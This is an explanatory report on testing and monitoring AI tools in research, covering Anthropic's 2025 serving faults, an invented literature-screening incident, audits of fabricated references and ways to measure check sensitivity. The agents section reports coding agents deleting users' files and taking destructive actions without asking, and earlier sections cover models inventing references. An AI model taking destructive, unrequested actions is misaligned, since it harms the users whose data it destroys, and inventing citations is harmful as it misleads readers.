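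The first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably stay there. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own services and Google's by September 16.

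The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on August 25 on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

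The third bug had a longer history. Before picking a token, the software finds the most probable candidates and discards the rest. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, had the chip run some steps with 32 bits. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround.

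In late August 2025, it released what it believed was a proper repair and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second compiler fault, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

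Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, which was sensible because the fault was erratic. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why the tests missed them

The first fault lasted more than three weeks before it became widespread, and it was hard to detect from a test score. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server while the invented institute ran its 600 relevant abstracts, about five abstracts would be affected. Even if the assistant got all five wrong, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, or about one standard error. The real loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

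Anthropic also releases changes to small groups first. It does not explain why this failed to expose the faults, but a small group is a poor test of software whose behaviour depends on load and batch size. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. Sticky routing probably added to the confusion, since one user could get a run of bad answers while a colleague got none.

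Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the requests that had failed. Most customers would want to keep these limits despite the delay. A customer with its own logs can reduce the delay by sending the provider the exact request and output.

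When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. It has since developed tests that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. These measures address faults in serving a model and would not necessarily catch faults in the product around it, such as those in Claude Code in spring 2026.

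### Records that link a fault to a result

A provider's account of a fault helps a research group only if the group knows what it was using at the time. The exposure to Anthropic's three faults varied by model, date and the company through which customers reached the model:

| Fault | Model | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; corrected September 4 to 16 | From August 12, at most 0.18% of requests | August 27 to September 16, under 0.0004% |
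| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | None | None |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | None | None |
| Compiler | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 | None | None |
| Compiler | Opus 3 (probable) | Late August to September 12 | None | None |
| Compiler | Sonnet 4 (possible) | From late August; no end date given | None | None |

Suppose a group extracted 2,000 values with Sonnet 4 between August 5 and 28, with one request per value. About 16 requests would have gone to the wrong servers if the group used Anthropic's own service, about four at most if it used Amazon's, and almost certainly none if it used Google's. If the group recorded only "Claude, summer 2025", it couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

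The monitoring log contains most of what the group needs to investigate a failure, as long as it also records the endpoint and the time zone. The group should keep the raw output as well as the cleaned value. If the spreadsheet has 240 where the paper has 204, the raw output shows whether the model or a person made the mistake.

Such a log is enough to establish what the system did, but correcting research also requires linking each output to the dataset row, analysis and paper that used it. A simple way to do this is to give every output an identifier and keep it in a column next to the value. When someone finds a fault, the group can then select the affected identifiers and list every result that depends on them.

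The group should store these records itself. OECD's *Professor Loses Two Years of Academic Work After ChatGPT Data Deletion* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, describes a University of Cologne professor who turned off ChatGPT's data consent option. This permanently deleted the professor's chat history, which held two years of grant applications and teaching materials.

### Three weeks of missed studies

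In the invented example, the institute screens 2,000 abstracts a week and adds 25 that experts know to be relevant. The assistant normally misses about 3% of relevant abstracts. This month it has missed three of the planted abstracts after one week, five after two and nine after three, passing the alarm threshold of seven. At the normal rate, it would miss nine or more out of 75 less than once in 1,000 such periods. The head of the reviews team switches screening off that afternoon.

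A tester then reruns the 600 relevant abstracts in the test set, and the assistant finds 97% of them, as it did at release. The test set goes straight to the assistant, but planted abstracts pass through the same import program as real ones, so the fault probably lies in that program. The saved inputs confirm that the program has been cutting off long abstracts since an update three weeks earlier. As a result, the assistant has excluded studies whose abstracts describe the participants near the end.

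The institute restores the old import program and checks that the nine abstracts are now imported in full. It then reruns all 6,000 real abstracts from those weeks, which costs only about $27, rather than trying to work out which were long enough to have been cut off. The rerun passes 95 abstracts that the assistant had excluded. Some of these changes are just variation between runs, so two people read all 95, which takes them under an hour, and find 27 relevant ones.

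The rerun also excludes some abstracts that the assistant had originally passed. The institute ignores those changes because people have already read these abstracts, and their decisions stand. About nine of the 300 relevant abstracts are still missing, which matches the normal miss rate of 3%.

Four reviews used the assistant during the three weeks:

| Review | Stage | Relevant abstracts recovered | Action |
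|---|---|---|---|
| A | Screening | 11 | Add them and continue |
| B | Extracting data | 9 | Add them and extract their data |
| C | Under review at a journal, after a last update of the search | 4 | Tell the co-authors and the editor, then repeat the analysis |
| D | Yearly update, published in the third week | 3 | Tell the co-authors and the journal, repeat the analysis, then correct or retract |

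C's and D's co-authors should hear about the fault on the day the institute confirms it, because one of them might be about to present the results. The institute should also tell C's editor, who can pause the peer review, and anyone who has downloaded D's dataset.

Review D had found that a therapy reduced anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.42. All three recovered studies turn out to be eligible. Together they give a reduction of only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.12. If all the studies estimate the same effect, the usual way to combine them is to weight each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The weights are 278 and 69, so the new estimate is

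(278 × 0.30 + 69 × 0.05) / (278 + 69) = 0.25

The new standard error is 1/√347, or 0.054, and the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.36. The therapy still appears to work, but the effect is a sixth smaller. The institute should publish a correction with the new figures, the three studies and the cause of the error. If the new interval had included zero, so that the review no longer supported its main conclusion, it would have been better to retract the paper and submit a new version.

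### Invented references and the case for retraction

The best-documented errors that models have introduced into published research are references to papers that don't exist. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, published in The Lancet in May 2026, found 4,046 of these fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

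The audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and invented references often lack a valid one, so it probably missed many. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references and compared the share they couldn't find with the equivalent share from before language models came into wide use. They estimated from the excess that four collections of papers contained 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

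Peer review is a weak safeguard against invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that over 98% of the papers in the Lancet audit had received no correction, retraction or other publisher action by February. The Journal of Medical Ethics did retract a paper whose author had used AI to identify sources without verifying them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, but that case also involved manipulated peer review.

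Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, argue that any paper with an invented reference should be retracted, partly because this might make authors check more carefully. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and notes that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. In one of the other papers, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented.

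Resnik's test is better for deciding whether readers can still rely on a paper, and it applies equally to a missed study or a misread sample size, but it doesn't determine what the author deserves. An invented reference is evidence that nobody opened the source, so an editor who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the paper before deciding that a correction is enough.

Faulty software can also produce false accusations. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects the first version of the same preprint, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. İlter searched again from the original bibliographies and checked unresolved references by hand. None of the 939 citations reported as untraceable corresponded to an invented reference. The main cause of the error was the software that read citations from PDF text. The new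 audit found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%, and nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted no citations. Finding the error required returning to the bibliographies, because rerunning the same software would have repeated it.

Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but the published review doesn't show whether a tool wrongly excluded a relevant study. The group that holds the logs may be the only one able to find that error.

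### Agents that act on files and instruments

An agent that can change files needs a faster response, because each further action can destroy data. In July 2026, within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.6, users reported that the model had deleted their files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a user who lost most of the files in a personal folder during a clean-up task.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, explained the deletions in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated a handful and found that they mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what it can reach) or automatic review of its actions. The agent tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given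 full access* points out that OpenAI had already documented that the model could take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. The company promised further safeguards and began to steer users towards safer permission settings.

Returning to an older model does not restore deleted files. In November 2026, a law professor at the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber pages and lost a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The professor recovered them from Dropbox. A research group should let agents work only on copies, and should store raw data where agents can't write to it and backups where agents can't reach them.

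If something goes wrong, the group should first stop the agent and withdraw its access, even before confirming the fault. It should then compare the backup with every file the agent could have changed. Without this check, people may never notice a small change such as an overwritten column in a dataset, though they would soon notice a missing folder.

Laboratory work is harder to protect because a used-up sample can't be restored from a backup. A person should approve any step that can't be undone. The instrument's own controls should enforce limits on temperature, pressure or dose, whatever commands the agent sends. The emergency stop should not depend on the agent's software.

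### Where to report a failure, and why few people do

An institute should report a fault to whoever can repair it, usually the provider or the vendor of the tool. Anthropic says that users' descriptions and examples helped it isolate the three faults of 2025. If a fault affected published work, the institute should also report it to the journal, whose correction becomes the public record.

Public databases are less suitable for ordinary research errors. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but a new incident must already have been reported elsewhere. Its record of the GPT-5.6 deletion rests on four articles from news sites and a blog. The person affected can report a case directly only if it is a "variant", which has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is the OECD's attempt to make reports comparable.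 The OECD says seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory.

Participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues were unsure where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to security flaws. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed points to the lack of a central body to receive such reports. Workshop participants also noted how much incident monitoring depends on news coverage. The news will not cover a tool that quietly misses 27 abstracts, so this monitoring is likely to overlook such failures.

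Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent about failures. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a candid written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the firms that best understand a failure are the most reluctant to document it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, adds that governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports that expose powerful companies to liability. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal reporting.

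NIST is planning guidance on AI incidents, including malfunctions as well as attacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) lists hallucinations among the malfunctions, but the planned guidance concentrates on harm to national security and public safety, so it would rarely apply to a faulty literature review.

Inside an institute, embarrassment is more likely than liability to keep people from reporting failures. McGregor points to aviation, where people report failures because they trust that the purpose is to prevent another one. In the invented example, the colleague who updated the import program may be the first to suspect what went wrong, and will be more willing to speak up if the last person who did so was thanked. The institute should write down what happened and when, including each step in the response, and share the account with other groups that use the same software.

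## Measuring whether the practices work

An incident record covers only the faults that somebody found. To judge its testing and monitoring as a whole, an organisation needs to know whether people carried out the checks they planned, whether those checks catch faults, and whether users get better results than they would without them.

### What a count of tests shows

Suppose the invented institute reports that it ran 52 weekly tests last year, sampled 10,400 extracted values and held every scheduled review. These figures show that staff did the work, but they would be the same if the tests could not detect anything. When an import program cut off long abstracts for three weeks, the test would have passed however often the institute ran it, because the test set bypassed that program.

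Counts are worth keeping because they show whether staff are carrying out the checks. The most useful are the share of planned checks that staff completed on time and the share of alarms they investigated. If staff investigated only seven of 12 alarms, the institute needs to improve its follow-up rather than add more monitoring.

### Predicted and observed error rates

Tests before release often don't predict the error rate in use, though a good test should. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that models can perform worse than expected in the real world even after the most rigorous testing.

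The hypothetical review assistant got 15 of 500 effect estimates wrong before release, or 3%. Suppose experts then check 2,000 estimates from live work and find 90 wrong, or 4.5%. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 3.2 points, so it is not clear evidence that the earlier test failed to predict live performance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small test before release, so checking more live work would not narrow the interval much.

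If the gap is real, the institute should compare the error rates for each type of paper. At the rates used earlier, 2% for ordinary papers and 12% for scans, the overall rate would rise from 3% to 5% if scans made up 10% of the test set but 30% of the papers in use, even if the rate for each type exactly matched the test. In that case, the test set needs a more realistic mix.

Matching average error rates can also hide a fault. An overall rate of 3% stays the same if error-prone scans stop arriving and the rate on ordinary papers rises from 2% to 3%. The two rates will also tend to match if the same grader marked both sets of outputs and missed the same kinds of errors.

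### The share of faults that escape

An escaped fault is one that testing missed and users found only after release. The institute calculates the share of escaped faults by dividing their number by the total number of faults found in that version. If testing found 30 faults and users found 10, the share is 25%.

This measure can get worse when an organisation looks harder for faults. If the institute improves its monitoring and finds 20 more faults in use, the share rises to 50%, even though its pre-release tests are just as good. It could lower the share by removing the form people use to report errors. A new version also looks good at first because users have had little time to find its faults, so the institute should compare versions after a similar amount of use. It should also count severe faults separately, because one reversed effect matters more than ten badly formatted tables.

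### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The most direct way to measure a check's sensitivity is to test it on known errors. In the invented example, a colleague takes 1,000 values that experts have verified, changes 50 of them, and mixes all 1,000 into the reviewers' normal work over several weeks. The reviewers catch 38 of the 50, a sensitivity of 76%. The colleague keeps a list of the changes and removes the planted values before they reach a dataset.

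When the institute released the assistant, it assumed that reviewers would catch 80% of errors. In the test, they caught 76% of 50 planted errors. At that rate, checking reduces an error rate of 3% to 0.7%, which is still within the 1% limit for effect estimates. But with so few planted errors, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 63% to 86%, and at 63% about 1.1% of the values would remain wrong. If the reviewers caught the same share of 200 planted errors, the interval would start at 70%, and the institute could be more confident that it was meeting the limit.

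The result also depends on which errors the colleague plants:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal point in the wrong place | 20 | 19 |
| Two digits swapped | 15 | 12 |
| Value from the wrong treatment group | 15 | 7 |

Suppose 10% of the assistant's real errors are misplaced decimal points, 30% are swapped digits and 60% are values from the wrong group. Weighting the three catch rates by these shares gives a sensitivity of about 62%, which is too low. The planted errors should therefore imitate errors the assistant has made, in about the same proportions.

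Sensitivity means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every value catches every error. Here the reviewers also flag 19 of the 950 correct values, or 2%. In 1,000 ordinary values, of which 30 are wrong, they would flag about 23 wrong values and 19 correct ones. That is acceptable if each false alarm only requires checking the paper again.

Reviewers should know that the institute plants errors, but not when. If they can tell that a test is under way, they will probably read more carefully than usual.

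The institute can test automated monitors in a similar way, using a separate copy of the system. It might put back the PDF converter that dropped minus signs and see which alarms go off. The earlier calculation that a weekly control chart has a 54% chance of catching a doubled error rate assumes that the chart works as designed. A trial can test that assumption and reveal practical faults, such as an alarm that goes to someone who no longer works there.

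A monitor's false alarm rate is harder to measure on live work, because nobody knows for certain which weeks were free of faults. An alarm that staff can't explain may be false, or it may be the first sign of a fault they haven't found.

### Time to detection and repair

Time to detection runs from the start of a fault until somebody recognises it, and time to repair runs from then until the fix. The dates that Anthropic published for its faults of 2025, and that Anthropic published for the Claude Code changes of 2026, give the total of the two:

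| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler fault, Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Compiler fault, Opus 3 (probable) | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 12 | 17 or 18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
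| Reasoning deleted after a break | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The end date of a fault is partly a matter of choice, and the start date can be too. On September 4, Anthropic began releasing its fix for the fault that sent requests to the wrong servers. It finished on its own services and Google's on September 16, 42 days after the fault began, and was still installing the fix on Amazon's when it published its account. The compiler fault already existed in 2024, but a workaround hid it until August 2025.

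Anthropic doesn't give a detection date for each fault, so outsiders can't divide most of these totals into detection time and repair time. For the fault that sent requests to the wrong servers, Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began. Detection therefore probably took longer than repair, so a more sensitive test would have helped more than faster engineers.

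The average time to find a fault covers only the faults that somebody found, so a better search can raise it. If an institute has found ten faults after an average of ten days, and a new audit then finds one that is 400 days old, the average rises to about 45 days. It is better to report the median and list the longest cases separately.

The number of days a fault lasts is also a poor measure of its harm. The three-week fault in the invented institute's import program affected 6,000 abstracts, but in a quiet month it might have affected a few hundred. The institute restored the old program within a day or so, but correcting a published review could take months. It should record the date of the restoration, the date of the correction, and the number of outputs affected.

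### Estimating the faults nobody has found

An organisation can estimate how many faults remain unfound by comparing the faults that two sources find separately. Suppose that in one year the invented institute's routine review finds 40 faults and its users report 30. Twelve faults are on both lists, so the two sources have found 58 different faults in total (40 + 30 − 12).

Users reported 12 of the 40 faults that the review found, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all faults, then their 30 reports are 30% of the total:

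total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

That leaves about 42 faults still to find. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked ones turn up in the next.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that users are equally likely to report a fault whether or not the review has found it. This is rarely true. Obvious faults tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the system has 60 more faults that neither the review nor users can detect, such as a tendency to exclude relevant abstracts that describe their participants in unusual terms. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 12 and the estimate 100, but the true total would be 160.

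The estimate can also be too high. If the institute publishes a list of known faults, users may stop reporting the ones on it. If they leave out six of the 12 shared faults, they report 24 in total and the overlap falls to six, so the estimate rises to 40 × 24 / 6, or 160. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same fault, and if that person misses four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 150.

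Even if every assumption holds, an overlap of 12 is small enough that chance alone could move the estimate by about a third in either direction. An institute shouldn't set a target for the estimate, but can use it to decide whether to keep looking. If the two sources tend to miss the same things and nothing discourages users from reporting, it is safest to treat 42 as a minimum.

The lists also give a second estimate of the review's sensitivity, 40%, because the review found 12 of the 30 faults that users reported. Reading the other 18 would show what kind of fault the review tends to miss.

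### Replaying past faults

The institute can also test a new check on past faults. It saves the inputs and the faulty software from each incident, then runs them again to see whether the check raises an alarm.

After the Claude Code problems of 2026, Anthropic tested its code-review tool on the faulty code changes behind the caching bug, which had deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now extending the tool to read additional code repositories during a review.

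This is useful evidence about one bug, but it doesn't show what share of bugs the tool catches, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often the tool raises false alarms on harmless changes. The company also knew which changes to examine and which code the tool would need to see, and a reviewer does not know either in advance. Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug was, so customers who relied on the latest public model for code review at the time would not have had it.

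A stronger trial would mix several past faults with harmless changes. Suppose the invented institute replays 20 faults and 80 harmless changes, and a new check flags 14 of the faults and eight of the harmless changes. Its sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%, and its false alarm rate is 10%. But if the institute designed the check with those 20 faults in mind, 70% is probably too optimistic. A fair test would use faults discovered after the institute finished the check.

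Replaying past faults also shows which parts of the system a check has to cover. For example, replaying the cut-off abstracts would show that the regression test needs to include the import program. But a replay can include only faults that somebody has found, so it leaves out the kinds that every check has missed.

### Do users get better results?

A check can catch many faults without improving research, for example if reviewers would have corrected the same errors anyway. To find out whether a check helps, an organisation has to compare final results, such as the share of wrong values in finished datasets, with and without it.

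One way to do this is to introduce a practice in phases. Suppose four departments of the invented institute already use the assistant, and the institute wants to know whether weekly sampling by experts improves their datasets. It starts the sampling in one department each quarter, in random order. Every quarter, auditors examine finished datasets from all four departments without knowing which have started the sampling. Sharing the findings during the trial would make the audit itself a form of monitoring, so the auditors withhold them from the departments until the trial ends, unless they find a serious error.

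The departments still waiting to start sampling show what would have happened without it. Suppose the error rate falls from 2.0% to 1.2% in departments with sampling, and from 2.0% to 1.5% in those still waiting, perhaps because the provider released a better model. Sampling then accounts for only about 0.3 points of the 0.8-point drop.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, auditors in such a trial would have to examine about 4,600 values, half with sampling and half without, which would take 230 hours at three minutes each. They would need even more because values from the same department tend to be similar. Several institutes could share the work. They should not withhold a check that guards against a known serious fault, so phased introduction is most suitable for additional checks.

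A different design tests the whole system by comparing assisted work with unaided work. The institute could assign papers at random to people who extract the values by hand or to people who use the assistant, then have experts grade both sets of values without knowing which is which. It should also count all the hours, including those spent on checking. If the assisted group does better, the assistant is worth having, but that doesn't prove that the monitoring contributed anything. To test the monitoring, the institute would need a third group that uses the assistant without monitoring.

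Measuring whether the practices work also requires several outcomes, because one may improve without the others. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging. It found that staff's perceived workload, efficiency logged by the software, adoption, safety and later outcomes did not consistently improve together. Output could be good on average and still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking. The studies were deliberately selected, so they don't show how common this is, but they are a good reason not to treat time saved as proof of better work.

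Researchers seldom study systems in use, at least in medicine. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, cites a review by Bedi and colleagues in which 95.4% of evaluation studies focused on accuracy, 4.6% considered deployment and 5% used real patient data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, argue that governments should collect and link data on AI use, incidents and later effects, because judging AI's impact requires evidence that its use caused those effects.

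### What NIST and ISO ask organisations to check

Both main voluntary standards call for organisations to examine their own checks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers this in Measure 4, a category on feedback about how well measurement works. Under 4.1, an organisation connects its measurements to the setting where people use the system and consults experts and users about them. Under 4.2, experts help judge whether the results show that the system performs consistently as intended. Under 4.3, the organisation uses these consultations and field data to document measurable improvements or declines.

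Other parts of the framework come closer to addressing whether the checks catch faults. Measure 1.2 calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective, including reports of errors, and Measure 2.13 calls for the same assessment of the testing process. The Playbook, NIST's optional companion to the framework, suggests comparing users' feedback with internal measures and a system's performance with that of humans. It also suggests measuring how quickly staff respond to errors and how well the process for reporting them works.

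None of these passages specifies a minimum sensitivity or a method such as planting errors. An institute could interview its users, record that they find the monitoring useful, and reasonably claim to have followed much of Measure 4 without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires organisations to choose monitoring methods that give valid results and to evaluate how effectively they manage AI. Internal auditors must check whether the organisation has put its own rules into effect and keeps to them. Senior managers must then review trends in audit results, monitoring results and corrective actions. Other clauses require organisations to monitor whether their controls work and to review whether each corrective action was effective, which is a good reason to replay a fault after repairing it.

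IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes that organisations are free to decide exactly what to monitor and measure. A certified organisation may therefore never have measured what share of errors its checks catch. A buyer who wants to know can ask for the results of its last trial with planted errors.

NIST has not yet shown that its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) works. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves that evaluation to future work and encourages users to assess for themselves whether the framework has helped. It lists nine expected benefits, such as clearer processes, greater awareness and better information sharing. All nine concern how an organisation works rather than the number of errors.

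### What surveys and audits have found

The most detailed figures on practice come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used a survey from 2024 in which 2,253 hospitals, or 51% of those asked, took part. The questions on testing concerned predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of returning to hospital, and not language models. The 1,587 hospitals that used such models answered as follows:

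| Check | Done for at least some models | Done for all or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first column makes practice look better than it is, because a hospital that monitors one model out of twenty counts the same as one that monitors all twenty. About one in six respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. But the share of hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

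*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey but counted a wider group of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models. Of these, 46.7% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 32.6% did not carry out any of them on most of their models.

They also compared this with the use of generative AI, which includes language models. Of the hospitals that did all three checks, 40% already used generative AI in their patient record systems, compared with 61% of those that did only one and 28% of those that did none. The most thorough hospitals were therefore not the quickest to adopt it.

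Adoption has since moved much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with about 32% a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from a broader survey question, since the earlier figure covered only AI built into patient record systems. The share using built-in AI still roughly doubled, to 61%. The paper gives no figures on testing or monitoring, so it doesn't establish whether hospitals' checks kept pace with adoption.

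All these answers are self-reported. The researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals that replied and those that didn't, such as size and location, but couldn't adjust for the possibility that hospitals with poor practices were less willing to reply. The percentages also show only that hospitals carried out checks, not that the checks caught anything. Research institutes may well do less, since a faulty literature search does not put a patient at immediate risk.

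Evidence from government is thinner. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has so far only planned to monitor the costs, performance and outcomes of its own AI uses, though these are the right things to measure (GAO 2026). In an audit of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that four of them, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, were not ready to share what they had learned because their policies did not require them to collect it. Other agencies therefore can't learn from them, for example, which testing requirements to put in a contract.

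None of these surveys and audits compares the results of organisations that test and monitor with those of similar organisations that don't, and Anthropic's accounts of its faults have no comparison group either. These sources therefore provide no controlled evidence that testing and monitoring lead to better research. The case for these practices rests on individual faults that checks have caught and on calculations of what a check should catch.

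### Cost, targets and independence

Measuring a check's sensitivity also helps an institute decide whether the check is worth its cost. The invented institute's experts spend ten hours a week on their sample of 200 values. Halving the sample would save 260 hours a year, worth $15,600 at $60 an hour. The control chart would then take an average of 2.6 weeks, instead of 1.9, to detect a doubled error rate. At 30 extra wrong values a week, the delay would add about 21 wrong values each time the rate doubled. If that happened twice a year, and reviewers checked every value and caught 76% of the wrong ones, about ten more wrong values a year would reach the datasets.

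The institute could spend the 260 hours checking 5,200 values a second time. The first check leaves about 37 errors in those values, and a second reviewer with the same sensitivity would remove about 28 of them. On these assumptions, second checks are the better use of the time. The advantage is smaller if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, and the institute still needs some random sampling to estimate its error rate.

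Cost per fault found would be a worse guide, because it favours checks that find many trivial faults. It would rank a program that spots missing commas above planted abstracts, which may reveal only one fault a year, even though that fault could change the conclusion of a review.

Any of these measures can become misleading once somebody has to meet a target for it. NIST warns in the Playbook that people can game measurements or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. A team with a target for escaped faults can log every typing error it finds during testing, which raises the total and lowers the share that escaped. A team with a target for repair time can close a case before confirming the fix. If managers want reviewers to catch 95% of planted errors, whoever plants them may start to choose easy ones.

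Reporting measures in pairs helps when improving one dishonestly would worsen the other. For example, raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lowers its sensitivity. The institute should also keep these figures out of performance reviews, since reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to find out which errors are planted.

Who does the measuring also matters. NIST's framework calls for regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, on the grounds that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 42001 requires impartial auditors but lets them come from inside the organisation. In the hospital survey by Chang and colleagues, 66% of hospitals made a dedicated committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI, and 60% made department heads responsible. Hospitals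 often did both. Department heads may know the work best, but they may have a conflict of interest if they chose the tool.

Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they can miss faults that only a specialist would recognise, such as the misread doses at Duke. They would also need access to confidential papers and logs.

A small institute can get some of the benefits of both by exchanging work with another institute. Each gives the other 200 verified values and the papers they came from. The partner changes some of the values, keeps the list of changes, and later reports how many the reviewers caught. The institute's own experts describe the errors they have seen in practice so that the planted errors are realistic, but they don't choose which values to change or calculate the result.
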